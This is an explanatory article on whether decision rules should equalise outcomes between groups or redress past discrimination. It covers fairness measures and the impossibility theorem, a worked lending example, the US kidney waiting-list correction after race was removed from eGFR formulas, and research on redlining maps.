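# Training algorithms to redress past discriminatory policies rather than to equalise outcomes between groups

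## Equal outcomes and redress as two aims for a decision rule

Banks, courts, employers and universities make many decisions about people with a decision rule, a procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision such as a loan approval. The rule is often a trained model with a cut-off. Research on algorithmic fairness studies how such rules affect groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which law or ethics forbids treating people worse. Most of this research pursues a parity target, where the developer tries to equalise a chosen statistic, such as the approval rate, across groups. A smaller line of work pursues a redress target, where the developer trains or corrects the rule toward the decisions that would be made in a target world, a hypothetical world in which a specified past discrimination did not occur.

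Designers can set a parity target from current figures alone, but to set a redress target they also need an account of what the discrimination did and to whom, and they can get that history wrong.

### Accurate records of an unequal past

To build a rule, a developer collects records of past cases. Each record holds facts about a person (income, savings, years in a job) and an outcome, called the label, which here is whether the person repaid the loan. A learning procedure then adjusts the weights in a formula until its predictions match the known labels as often as possible. For a new applicant, the formula gives a score, such as an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and the lender approves everyone who scores above a cut-off.

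The procedure keeps any pattern that helps prediction, whatever its cause. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2022) recounts the usual example, Amazon's recruiting tool. Amazon began work on the tool in 2014 and trained it on ten years of its own employment data, mostly about men. The developers removed gender from the inputs, but the tool still gave lower scores to applicants who had attended a women's college or belonged to a women's organisation, because those facts stood in for gender. Amazon tried to adjust the tool, but it kept relying on substitutes for gender, and the company retired it.

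*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term historical bias for cases in which a model produces unwanted results even though its developers measured and sampled the world perfectly. In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned one woman in twenty would have been accurate. That does not settle whether a search engine should return those results, and Google chose to show more women. Better measurement helps when arrest counts stand in for crime and police patrol some districts more heavily than others, but it does not correct historical bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for remedies other than improving data quality. A developer can re-weight the records toward a counterfactual world, which is one way to pursue redress, or constrain the model's outputs, which is the usual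 way to pursue parity. According to that paper, re-weighting embeds a judgement about how the world should have been. Constraining outputs also embeds a judgement, though a less visible one, about which statistic should be equal.

### Three group measures and the impossibility theorem

Much of the argument about parity concerns that choice of statistic. Three measures come up throughout the literature:

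- Demographic parity: every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate.
- Equalised odds: among people with the same actual outcome, every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate, so the rule makes each kind of error equally often in each group.
- Calibration: a given score carries the same probability of the outcome in every group.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that when researchers speak of equal outcomes, they usually mean demographic parity. The conflict between the other two became public in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied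 that a high-risk rating meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

Both findings were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a little arithmetic why they went together. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Correctly flagged reoffenders then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high-risk rating who do not reoffend. Dividing by the 1 − p of the group that does not reoffend gives

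FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates (p), their false positive rates (FPR) and false negative rates (FNR) cannot both be equal. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If, for illustration, each group had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent, the formula would give an FPR of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. Redesigning the tool could not change these FPRs unless the base rates, PPV or FNR also changed.

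Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores. They required that a score be calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and that the same hold for people who do not have it. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases nearly holds. Researchers call the result the impossibility theorem, or the impossibility of fairness.

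Both proofs take the base rates as given. Someone who aims at redress would dispute this starting point, since a past policy may have pushed the base rates apart. Without that policy, they might be closer together or equal. The conflict between the measures would shrink to that extent in the world that redress aims for, though it would remain in the actual world.

### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

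Working out what the base rates would have been takes a model of causes. A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables its author assumes to influence which others. For a lender that looks only at wealth, a small one might be:

```
group ---> past policy ----> wealth ---> approval
group ---> other causes ---> wealth
```

In the graph, group membership affects approval only through wealth, which makes wealth a mediator. Group membership affects wealth by two routes, one through the past policy and one through other causes. The effect along each route is a path-specific effect, meaning the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen routes.

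To compute a counterfactual, the analyst holds fixed whatever the imagined change would not affect, alters one element of the graph, and recalculates everything that depends on it. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from university admissions in which girls face barriers at school that lower their entrance exam scores. Demographic parity would require equal admission rates for women and men, whatever their qualifications. Under the counterfactual approach, the analyst imagines a female applicant as male and raises her exam score as well, because a boy would not have faced the same barriers. A rule is counterfactually fair if her chance of admission stays the same.

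That thought experiment changes the person's group, whereas a redress target, as the term is used here, keeps the group fixed and removes the policy from the history. In the lender's graph, changing the group alters wealth along both routes, but removing the policy alters it along only one and leaves any gap produced by the other causes in place. The developer therefore has to specify which routes count as the wrong.

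### A lender and 200 applicants

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 applicants, and the lender approves everyone whose wealth is above a fixed line. In group A, 60 people pass, and in group B, 30 do. Part of the difference comes from a past policy that kept people in B from building wealth, as redlining did in American cities. Economists estimate that 45 people in B would have passed without the policy. Assume for the moment that the policy neither helped nor harmed group A.

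| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Change from the unadjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 60 | 30 | none |
| Parity target, with extra loans | 60 | 60 | 30 more in B |
| Parity target, same number of loans | 45 | 45 | 15 more in B, 15 fewer in A |
| Redress target | 60 | 45 | 15 more in B |

The redress target benefits the 15 people in B who would have passed but for the policy. The parity target of 60 and 60 brings in 30 people, at least 15 of whom would have fallen below the line even without the policy. Approving those people would not undo an effect of the policy, though there may be other good reasons to do it.

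The parity target of 45 approvals for each group gives B as many approvals as redress does, but it takes 15 away from A and may not reach the same individuals in B. If the lender lowers the wealth cut-off for B until 45 people pass, it admits the 15 who are now closest below the old cut-off. These may include a family that the policy never touched, while a family that lost a house through the policy is still too far below to qualify. The 15 admitted are the same people redress would admit only if the policy left everyone's wealth rank unchanged, or at least moved no one across the new cut-off. To reach the right individuals, a lender has to estimate the wealth each applicant would have had without the policy, which is much harder than estimating one number for the group.

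The parity and redress targets are the same when both groups would have passed at the same rate in the target world. If the figures for A are unchanged, this happens when the policy accounts for the whole gap, so that 60 people in B would have passed without it. If the policy accounts for none of the gap, redress leaves the unadjusted rule unchanged. Redress can also raise B's approval rate above A's. If 70 people in B would have passed without the policy, the lender would approve 70 in B and 60 in A.

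The assumption about group A may be wrong, because the policy may have steered cheap credit or rising house prices toward A. If only 50 people in A would have passed without the policy, the target world has 50 approvals in A and 45 in B. The policy's harm to B then accounts for 15 of the original gap of 30, its benefit to A for 10, and other causes for 5. Full redress would withdraw approval from 10 people in A who may have done nothing wrong themselves. A lender could instead approve 60 people in A and 45 in B, but it ought to say that it is correcting the losses from the policy and leaving the gains in place.

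These figures also hold only if the lender can make more loans. If it had money for only 90, it would have to raise the approval cutoff. If approvals then fell in the same proportion in both groups, about 51 people in A and 39 in B would get loans. A would lose nine approvals even if it had gained nothing from the policy.

The 15 extra borrowers in B may struggle to repay, because they don't have the wealth they would have had without the discriminatory policy. Actual-world accuracy measures how well predictions match the outcomes that occur in the world as it is, and target-world accuracy measures how well they match the outcomes that researchers estimate or simulate for the target world. A rule can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that everyone above the line repays and nobody below it does. The unadjusted rule then predicts actual outcomes perfectly and satisfies equalised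 odds. The redress rule is less accurate in the actual world and violates equalised odds, because it gives loans to 15 of the 70 people in B who will default and to nobody in A who will.

### Three proposals behind the idea

The perfect predictor that approves 60 and 30 is close to the test that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use to sort fairness measures in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*. They call a measure bias-preserving if a model that reproduces its labels without error always satisfies it. Equalised odds and calibration are bias-preserving, as are most other measures. Of the 20 in a 2018 review, 13 pass the test outright. A measure that such a model can fail is bias-transforming, and a developer who uses one must decide which inequalities the rule should keep. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, arguing that EU non-discrimination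 law aims to change unequal conditions as well as to treat like cases alike.

One of their cases is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to assign A-level grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It tied pupils' grades to their school's earlier results, which lowered the grades of strong pupils at weak schools. After an outcry, officials raised grades to match teachers' predictions. This fixed a technical fault but not the inequalities in schooling that had made some schools weak.

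The classification helps to counter the assumption that a rule is fair once its error rates are equal between groups. It gives no basis for choosing between parity and redress, because demographic parity, counterfactual fairness and methods that use path-specific effects, which come closest to a redress target, all count as bias-transforming. Conditional demographic parity also counts. It requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some further respect, such as salary. If the lender conditions on wealth, the unadjusted rule satisfies the measure completely, because it approves everyone above the wealth line in both groups and nobody below it. A bias-transforming measure can therefore leave the whole effect of the policy in place. Wachter and colleagues concede that developers may pick convenient conditions, and they want the choice published so that others can contest it.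 They also warn that enforcing demographic parity blindly could give loans to people who cannot repay and so deepen the inequality. The warning also applies to the redress rule, though less strongly, since that rule approves fewer such people.

Davis and colleagues go further and would abandon fairness as the goal. They argue that fair machine learning is based on the assumption that society already rewards merit and that only small distortions need correcting. "Algorithmic reparation" would direct resources to those whom institutions have denied them, taking into account how race, sex, class and disability combine. For Amazon, this could mean giving more weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people, and possibly lowering scores that track stereotypes of white masculinity. For criminal sentencing, it could mean a higher threshold before a Black defendant counts as high-risk,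 and a statistical adjustment for heavy policing. If a hiring tool cannot serve these ends, they argue, employers should not use machine learning for hiring at all. The proposal also covers who curates the data and whether affected communities help build the system.

This is much broader than a counterfactual training target, and in one respect the two conflict. Legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer, identifiable victims and a demonstrable link between the wrong and the loss. *Algorithmic Reparation* drops that requirement, on the argument that structural oppression is too diffuse to trace in this way. A redress target has a similar requirement, because the developer must name a policy and estimate its effect. The article also leaves causal notions of fairness out of its review, remarking in a footnote that critics have found similar weaknesses in them. It offers no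 equivalent of the figure 45, so it doesn't define when the lender's correction would be complete. Its supporters could answer that a precise figure for one policy leaves out everything else that happened to group B. They would see the 15 remaining points of the gap in the example as a reason to continue the correction.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, shares the dissatisfaction but moves the remedy away from the decision. His "substantive algorithmic fairness" has three steps. Reformers first diagnose whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. They then look for upstream reforms that narrow the disparity and downstream reforms that make an unfavourable decision less harmful. They only then consider whether an algorithm can help, and may well conclude that it can't. In pretrial justice, Green's upstream reforms include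 education and affordable housing, and his downstream reforms are to detain fewer people and respond to high risk with support. Narrowing the disparity brings base rates together, which removes the condition that the impossibility theorem depends on. Lowering the stakes makes the remaining conflict matter less.

Green says he does not want substantive equality turned into a mathematical model, because that would narrow and distort it. A redress target is at least part of such a model. It takes its standard from outside the record, as he would want, but applies it at the single decision point he wants reformers to look beyond. For the lender, his approach would mean closing the wealth gap or reducing the harm of going without a loan. Those reforms could help people in B who will never apply for a loan, but they are mostly beyond a lender's power, and the lender still has to decide on its 200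 applications.

### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Recent work that uses the term "reparation" has moved further from any training target. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, expand the earlier article into a book arguing for repair and redress in place of fairness. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, apply the idea to making datasets. They followed Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group that builds lists of abusive slurs and safety tests for language models with people who have experienced or responded to online abuse. The group's difficulties concerned fair pay for contributors and who should govern the finished data. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) uses "reparation" in another sense, to mean what organisations do after an AI system has injured someone.

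Green (2026), in *Algorithmic Realism*, also judges algorithms by their practical effects rather than their mathematical properties. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about an early project in Memphis, where his team built a model to predict which properties needed investment, but the city had no money to act on the predictions. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, similarly holds that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely related to what happens to people. If that is right, it counts against redress targets as much as parity targets, since approving 45 people in B does them little good if the loan terms are ruinous.

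Technical researchers have stayed closer to the counterfactual idea. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) connects bias-transforming measures to the FiND world, a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. It argues that in this world fairness measures no longer conflict with each other, and fairness no longer conflicts with accuracy. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) proposes to predict the decision a person deserves. It assumes that, among people with the same predictive facts, the deserved decision does not vary with the protected attribute. The paper acknowledges that a coin flip would also meet this condition, and the lender's unadjusted rule would meet it too if wealth is one of those facts.

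The philosophy paper *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) urges more caution in using evidence to punish people if that evidence would no longer indicate the outcome in a nearby world without the relevant injustices. Unlike a redress target, this test can be met without correcting the effects of a past policy. The lender's evidence about wealth passes, because wealth would presumably help to predict repayment in a just society too, but the 15 people in B whom the policy pushed below the line still don't get a loan.

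## Kidney transplant waiting times recalculated without a race adjustment

In January 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules for allocating donated organs, began requiring hospitals to restore time on the kidney waiting list that Black candidates had lost because of a race adjustment in a medical formula. For many patients, hospitals could work out the lost time from an old blood test, whereas the lender in the earlier example had no way to look up the wealth each applicant would have had without the past policy.

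### The multiplier and the threshold of 20

Doctors usually use a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A healthy adult under 60 has an eGFR above 90 millilitres a minute, and a patient below 15 will eventually need dialysis or a transplant. Adults on the waiting list start building up waiting time once their eGFR is 20 or less, or from the day they began dialysis if that came first. Patients with more waiting time generally get an offer of a kidney sooner.

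The older formulas also contained a term for race. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* traces it to studies published in the 1990s, in which Black participants had higher creatinine levels. The researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, an explanation the article calls a misconception and a stereotype. The 2009 equation of the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. Across the formulas in use, the race term raised results by about 16 to 21 per cent, according to Oza (2026) in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*.

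If the 2009 equation gives 19 before the race term, the laboratory reports 19 for a white patient, and waiting time can start. For a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine, it reports 19 × 1.159 = 22, which is above the threshold of 20. The Black patient's unadjusted value has to fall to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3, before the reported figure reaches 20. If kidney function declines by 2 points a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes about 1.4 years, and the Black patient's waiting time starts that much later unless they start dialysis sooner.

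### Dropping the factor and refitting the equation

There are two ways to take race out of the calculation, and they can give different answers. One is to keep the 2009 equation and drop the 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, that leaves

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age.

The other is to use the equation that CKD-EPI published in 2021, after fitting the formula again without a race variable. For the same man it is

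eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

A 65-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.2 would get these results:

| Calculation | If he is Black | If he is not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race factor | 22 | 19 |
| 2009 equation, factor dropped | 19 | 19 |
| 2021 equation | 21 | 21 |

Dropping the race factor applies the curve meant for non-Black patients to everyone. The 2021 equation was fitted to all participants together, so its result falls between the old results for Black and non-Black patients. Under the 2021 equation, the Black man in the table still misses the threshold, and so does a white man who would have qualified under the old formula.

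Both methods treat the two men alike, but they imply different target worlds. OPTN's committees considered requiring the 2021 equation but decided to accept any race-neutral one (Poff, 2022, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*). A hospital that submitted this man's old laboratory report, showing 22 and 19, could therefore gain him waiting time that a recalculation with the 2021 equation would not. OPTN also took no waiting time away from white candidates who would have started accruing it later under the 2021 equation.

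### How hospitals restored the time

A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a race-neutral equation, and OPTN banned race-based equations for its purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban covered only new calculations, and *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that it did nothing for Black patients already on the list. OPTN's board unanimously approved a second policy for those patients that December.

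The committees behind the policy first planned to make it voluntary, because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. In the public consultation, most of the pressure went the other way. Respondents wanted every hospital to take part, so that a candidate's correction would not depend on where he or she had registered. The final policy gave hospitals until 3 January 2024 to complete four steps:

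1. Tell all their kidney candidates about the review.
2. Search the records of every candidate registered as Black or African American for an eGFR above 20 that would have been 20 or less under a race-neutral calculation.
3. Send the evidence to OPTN, which then moved the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that test.
4. Tell all candidates whether they were eligible, and certify to OPTN that the review was complete.

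The evidence could be a single dated laboratory report with one eGFR for Black patients and another for everyone else. Large commercial laboratories had printed both figures, so many hospitals did not need to recalculate. Hospitals without such a report sent the original race-based result with their own recalculation. Guidance in the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) advised hospitals to look for race-based results even if they had never used a race-based formula themselves, because a patient's earlier doctors might have used one.

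Some committee members wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis, arguing that many had lost time because a doctor referred them late, which happens to patients of every race. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could have caused the late referral. The committees settled on a test that tied the lost time more closely to the formula. A dialysis patient with an old result of 22 that becomes 19 gets time back, because the two figures fall on either side of the threshold. A patient whose only record shows 14 becoming 11 gets none, even though their eGFR may well have passed through the low twenties earlier without being recorded.

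### A target world with one changed number

OPTN aimed to redress past losses rather than equalise outcomes, so it did not set a share of transplants for Black candidates. Poff writes that the policy lets OPTN give candidates the "exact amount of waiting time they would have received" under a race-neutral formula. The committees considered giving everyone the same amount of time but rejected the idea because individual losses varied so much.

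Few past wrongs can be corrected this precisely. The race adjustment was a known number in a published formula, and laboratories had dated the test results. A hospital could recalculate a result without the adjustment, check whether it crossed the threshold of 20, and read the date from the record. It did not have to estimate how anyone's income or education would have developed, as a court or government must when it asks what would have happened if a family had kept its land.

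Calling the correction "exact" overstates its precision. Under the ordinary rule, a patient whose eGFR falls to 20 before joining the list gets no credit for the months before registration, unless dialysis has started. The correction does count those months. Suppose a Black patient's test in December 2020 gave an eGFR of 22 with the race adjustment and 19 without it, and the patient joined the list in June 2022. The restored waiting time starts in December 2020, whereas a white patient with a 19 on the same day and the same registration date would start in June 2022. The difference makes sense if the inflated result delayed the Black patient's referral. But the calculation assumes that this patient would otherwise have registered on the day of the test, and a laboratory report can't show that, or which of the two figures the doctor relied on.

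The policy corrects an input to an allocation rule without retraining a model. Waiting time counts as much as before in ranking candidates, and only its start date changes. The 2021 equation is a refitted model, but the correction does not require it. Poff calls the policy "restorative justice", and Rohan Khazanchi, a physician who led the main study of its effects, described it to Oza as a "reparative intervention". Neither uses the term "algorithmic reparation", which Davis and colleagues apply to a much broader programme. Their objection that structural oppression is too diffuse to trace applies less here, because this wrong was recorded as a number on laboratory reports.

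### Time restored and transplants gained

In the first year OPTN processed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients. Half of the corrected registrations gained at least 1.7 years of waiting time, a quarter gained 2.9 years or more, and the largest gain was 21 years, according to the *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). All 230 active kidney programmes certified that they had finished. By then 2,709 of the corrected candidates had received a kidney from a deceased donor, though some would have received one without the extra time.

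Khazanchi and colleagues tried to isolate the policy's effect in a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 9 March 2026. They compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* reports that more than 21,000 candidates had been credited with extra waiting time, 1.7 years on average, and that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

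That is a modest gain, and a before-and-after comparison can't show for certain that the policy caused all of it. The ban on race-based formulas had begun only months earlier, and other things were changing too. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates in the year after the ban, but also in every other group.

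The rise has since levelled off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, told HCPLive that this was because the policy had repaid "a historical debt". A one-off correction would be expected to raise transplant rates only while the people who were owed time move through the queue. Garimella thinks the remaining problem is getting onto the list at all.

### Effects on other candidates

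A donated kidney can go to only one person, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down. Yet Khazanchi and colleagues found that non-Black candidates were no less likely to receive a transplant after the policy. In an editorial published with the study, several physicians took this as a rebuttal of "zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more cautious and told Oza that a growing supply of kidneys might explain it. Howell had earlier reported that total kidney transplants rose about 10 per cent, from 24,435 in the year before the July 2022 ban to 26,835 in the year after, which makes this explanation plausible. With more kidneys available, non-Black candidates could do as well as before and still receive fewer than they would have without the correction.

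If non-Black patients did receive fewer transplants, that alone would not make the correction unfair. The old formula had put some of them ahead of Black patients with the same test results, an advantage they would not have had in the target world. But like the people in the lender's group A who gained from the past policy, they did nothing wrong, and losing a place in the queue can seriously harm a patient with failing kidneys.

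### Patients without a place on the list or a record

The correction helps only patients who got onto the waiting list. Patients who were never referred because their eGFR was inflated have no waiting time to correct, and neither do those who died before being listed. Many listed patients also lacked the laboratory records needed for a correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one hospital had identified for correction. By April 2024, 61 of them had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Of the remaining 213 patients, 109 gained waiting time and 104 had no usable laboratory record. Patients who gained nothing were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis, taken too late to show when they had crossed the threshold.

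Patients who saw a doctor regularly while their kidneys were failing are the most likely to have the records the policy requires. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy "inherently prioritizes people who had consistent access to care" and that it might be making some inequities slightly worse. The people it leaves out may include some whom the formula harmed most. OPTN could have estimated their start dates from later tests and a typical rate of decline, but then it could no longer have claimed that its corrections were exact.

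OPTN has tried to make the searches more thorough. Since 10 September 2025, its *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) has required hospitals to have a written procedure for confirming each candidate's race and deciding which records to check. A candidate registered under another racial category cannot qualify, whatever the laboratory report shows. Hospitals must still review every new candidate, and they had until 11 September 2026 to notify everyone registered since January 2024 of the outcome.

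### Lawsuits and current status

Restored waiting time cannot compensate patients who already have a kidney for the years they spent waiting. Anthony Randall, a Black patient at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, had been waiting for more than five years when he sued the hospital and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit contractor that managed the national list, in April 2023. Offner (2025) writes that Randall received a transplant only after he sued, and that he believes he would have had one by 2022 without the race factor.

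In 2024 a federal judge let Randall's main discrimination claims proceed but dismissed his claim that UNOS had breached a duty of trust towards him (Midpage, *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, 2024). The similar claim against the hospital survived. In February 2026 the judge was considering whether Randall could sue on behalf of thousands of other patients (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). The same month, a judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's suit against UNOS to go ahead under Title VI, the federal ban on race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026).

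UNOS has argued in one of these proposed class actions that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals should calculate the scores, as Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports. OPTN could restore waiting time without resolving this dispute over who was responsible for the formula, but a court has to resolve it before it can order anyone to pay.

The correction has also outlasted a change in federal policy on race. In June 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal health insurance agency, stated in a new rule that hospitals should not base allocation or transplant decisions on race. The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden's Organ Transplant by Race Policy* (2026) welcomed the rule. But the rule governs a separate programme to increase kidney transplants and did not repeal OPTN's correction.

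## Mortgage lending after redlining

Hospitals could often look up how much waiting time a kidney patient had lost, but no comparable record exists for the American families who could not get mortgages in the mid-twentieth century, or for their descendants, who now apply for loans with less money behind them. For such cases, *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia et al., 2022) proposes first estimating what the data on loan applicants would look like without historical bias, then designing an intervention to close the gap between the estimated and actual data. The paper contains one study for each step.

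US mortgage lenders rely most on two ratios when deciding whether to lend. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the price of the house, so it falls when the buyer makes a larger down payment. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. Research cited by So and colleagues found that online lenders approved white and non-white applicants at equal rates when these ratios and similar facts were the same, although they charged Black and Hispanic borrowers more interest. Their approvals therefore met a form of conditional demographic parity. But both ratios depend on wealth, and in 2019 median wealth was $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans.

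### A short history of redlining

In 1933 the federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) to rescue homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. After refinancing over a million loans, HOLC drew maps of 239 cities that graded the lending risk of each neighbourhood from A, in green, to D, in red. Its notes treated Black, Jewish and some immigrant residents as a "detrimental influence" (Hynsjö and Perdoni, 2024, *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination*). The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured private lenders against default but refused to insure loans in the poor urban areas where most Black city dwellers lived. By 1949 it was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes, so a refusal could shut a family out of the main way Americans build wealth. Congress banned this discrimination in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Lenders then made more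 loans to Black buyers, but mostly in segregated areas and often on worse terms, and many of those buyers lost their homes in the foreclosure crisis that began in the late 2000s.

### Areas graded D and their neighbours

In their first study, So and colleagues estimated what a D grade did to a neighbourhood. They laid digitised HOLC maps over census figures from 1940 to 2016 and compared each D area with up to 100 better-graded areas within 15 kilometres. For a D area in Boston, the comparison areas included parts of Cambridge and Brookline.

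Areas that close together can still differ in ways that affect house prices, so the researchers adjusted the comparison with propensity scores, which are the estimated probabilities that an area would get a D given its population, density, share of white residents, degree of segregation, rents and age of buildings. In one analysis, they matched D areas with better-graded areas that had similar scores. In the other, they gave more weight to the comparison areas that most resembled D areas, and trimmed the most extreme weights. They interpreted the remaining difference as the effect of a D grade on the areas that received one.

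Homes in D areas were worth less throughout the period. The gap narrowed slightly in the 1970s, widened again until the 2000s, narrowed while subprime lenders were expanding, and then grew sharply after the foreclosures. So and colleagues also estimated the return from buying a home and holding it for ten years. In the 1940s, the return in D areas was 16 to 20 percentage points lower than in comparison areas. That gap closed after the Fair Housing Act and for a time reversed, but by 2016 it was about as wide as it had been before the Act. (The formula printed in the paper divides the change in price by the later price instead of the purchase price, which makes gains look smaller and losses larger than in an ordinary return.)

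Homeownership among non-white residents was higher in D areas, by about 10 percentage points after the Act. To So and colleagues, this is "predatory inclusion" rather than a benefit of the grade, because Black families could at last get mortgages, but mainly for homes in segregated areas where prices lagged.

### Whether the maps caused the harm

So and colleagues treat the D grade as a sign of how officials and estate agents saw a neighbourhood in the late 1930s. They concede that differences not recorded in their data could explain part of the gaps, and they present the study as support for other evidence rather than proof on its own. Economists and historians still disagree about how much harm the maps themselves did.

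The main evidence against the maps' influence is timing. HOLC had finished lending before the maps were ready. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) shows that the FHA was already excluding poor urban neighbourhoods before HOLC mapped them, and that its pattern of insurance hardly changed afterwards. HOLC, by contrast, lent widely in those neighbourhoods and to Black homeowners. This evidence comes from more than 16,000 loans that HOLC made or the FHA insured, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The FHA drew its own maps, but they have not survived.

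Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues add in *The HOLC Maps* that racial bias in drawing the maps can explain at most 4 to 20 per cent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated (D) zones. This implies that most of those households lived in places that would have received a D on economic grounds alone. The grades still reflected earlier discrimination, which had limited where Black families could live, but on this estimate much of the wrong was done before the maps were drawn.

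By contrast, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared homes on either side of a map boundary, usually a few blocks apart. Even these close neighbours had been developing differently before the maps, so the economists weighted a set of comparison boundaries to match their earlier trends. They also looked separately at boundaries that HOLC seemed to have drawn for arbitrary reasons, such as closing a shape on the map, where the two sides had been developing alike. They estimate that the maps account for about 40 per cent of the gap in house values between D and C areas from 1950 to 1980, and for 15 to 30 per cent of the gap in homeownership. Many of the effects fade after 1970.

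If homes a few blocks apart were already on different paths, the areas So and colleagues compare, which are up to 15 kilometres apart, probably were too, and matching on 1940 figures alone can't correct for that. The comparison could also underestimate the damage from redlining. HOLC had finished the maps by 1940, so if a D grade had already lowered rents, matching areas on rent would hide some of its effect.

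Hynsjö and Perdoni compare areas in different cities. HOLC mapped only cities with more than 40,000 residents, so they trained a model on the real maps to predict grades for neighbourhoods in smaller cities. The model gave the right grade to more than 90 per cent of the areas they had held back for testing. They then compared how real D areas and predicted D areas changed after HOLC drew the maps. By 1940 property values had fallen in the real D areas, and the loss lasted until the early 1980s. They find no effect in present-day cities, and describe their results as a "middle-ground" in the dispute.

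Some of the newest research examines who saw the HOLC maps. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which oversaw HOLC, had a policy of keeping them confidential. But *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (The Metropole, 2023) reports that the board ran mapping workshops for several hundred lending institutions, using HOLC's maps as the model. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) argue in the *American Journal of Public Health* that the board also shared the maps themselves with private lenders and knew how lenders would use them. If they are right, the maps could have influenced private lending without going through the FHA. Statistical comparisons are still the better guide to how many loans lenders refused because of the maps, since evidence about circulation can't show this.

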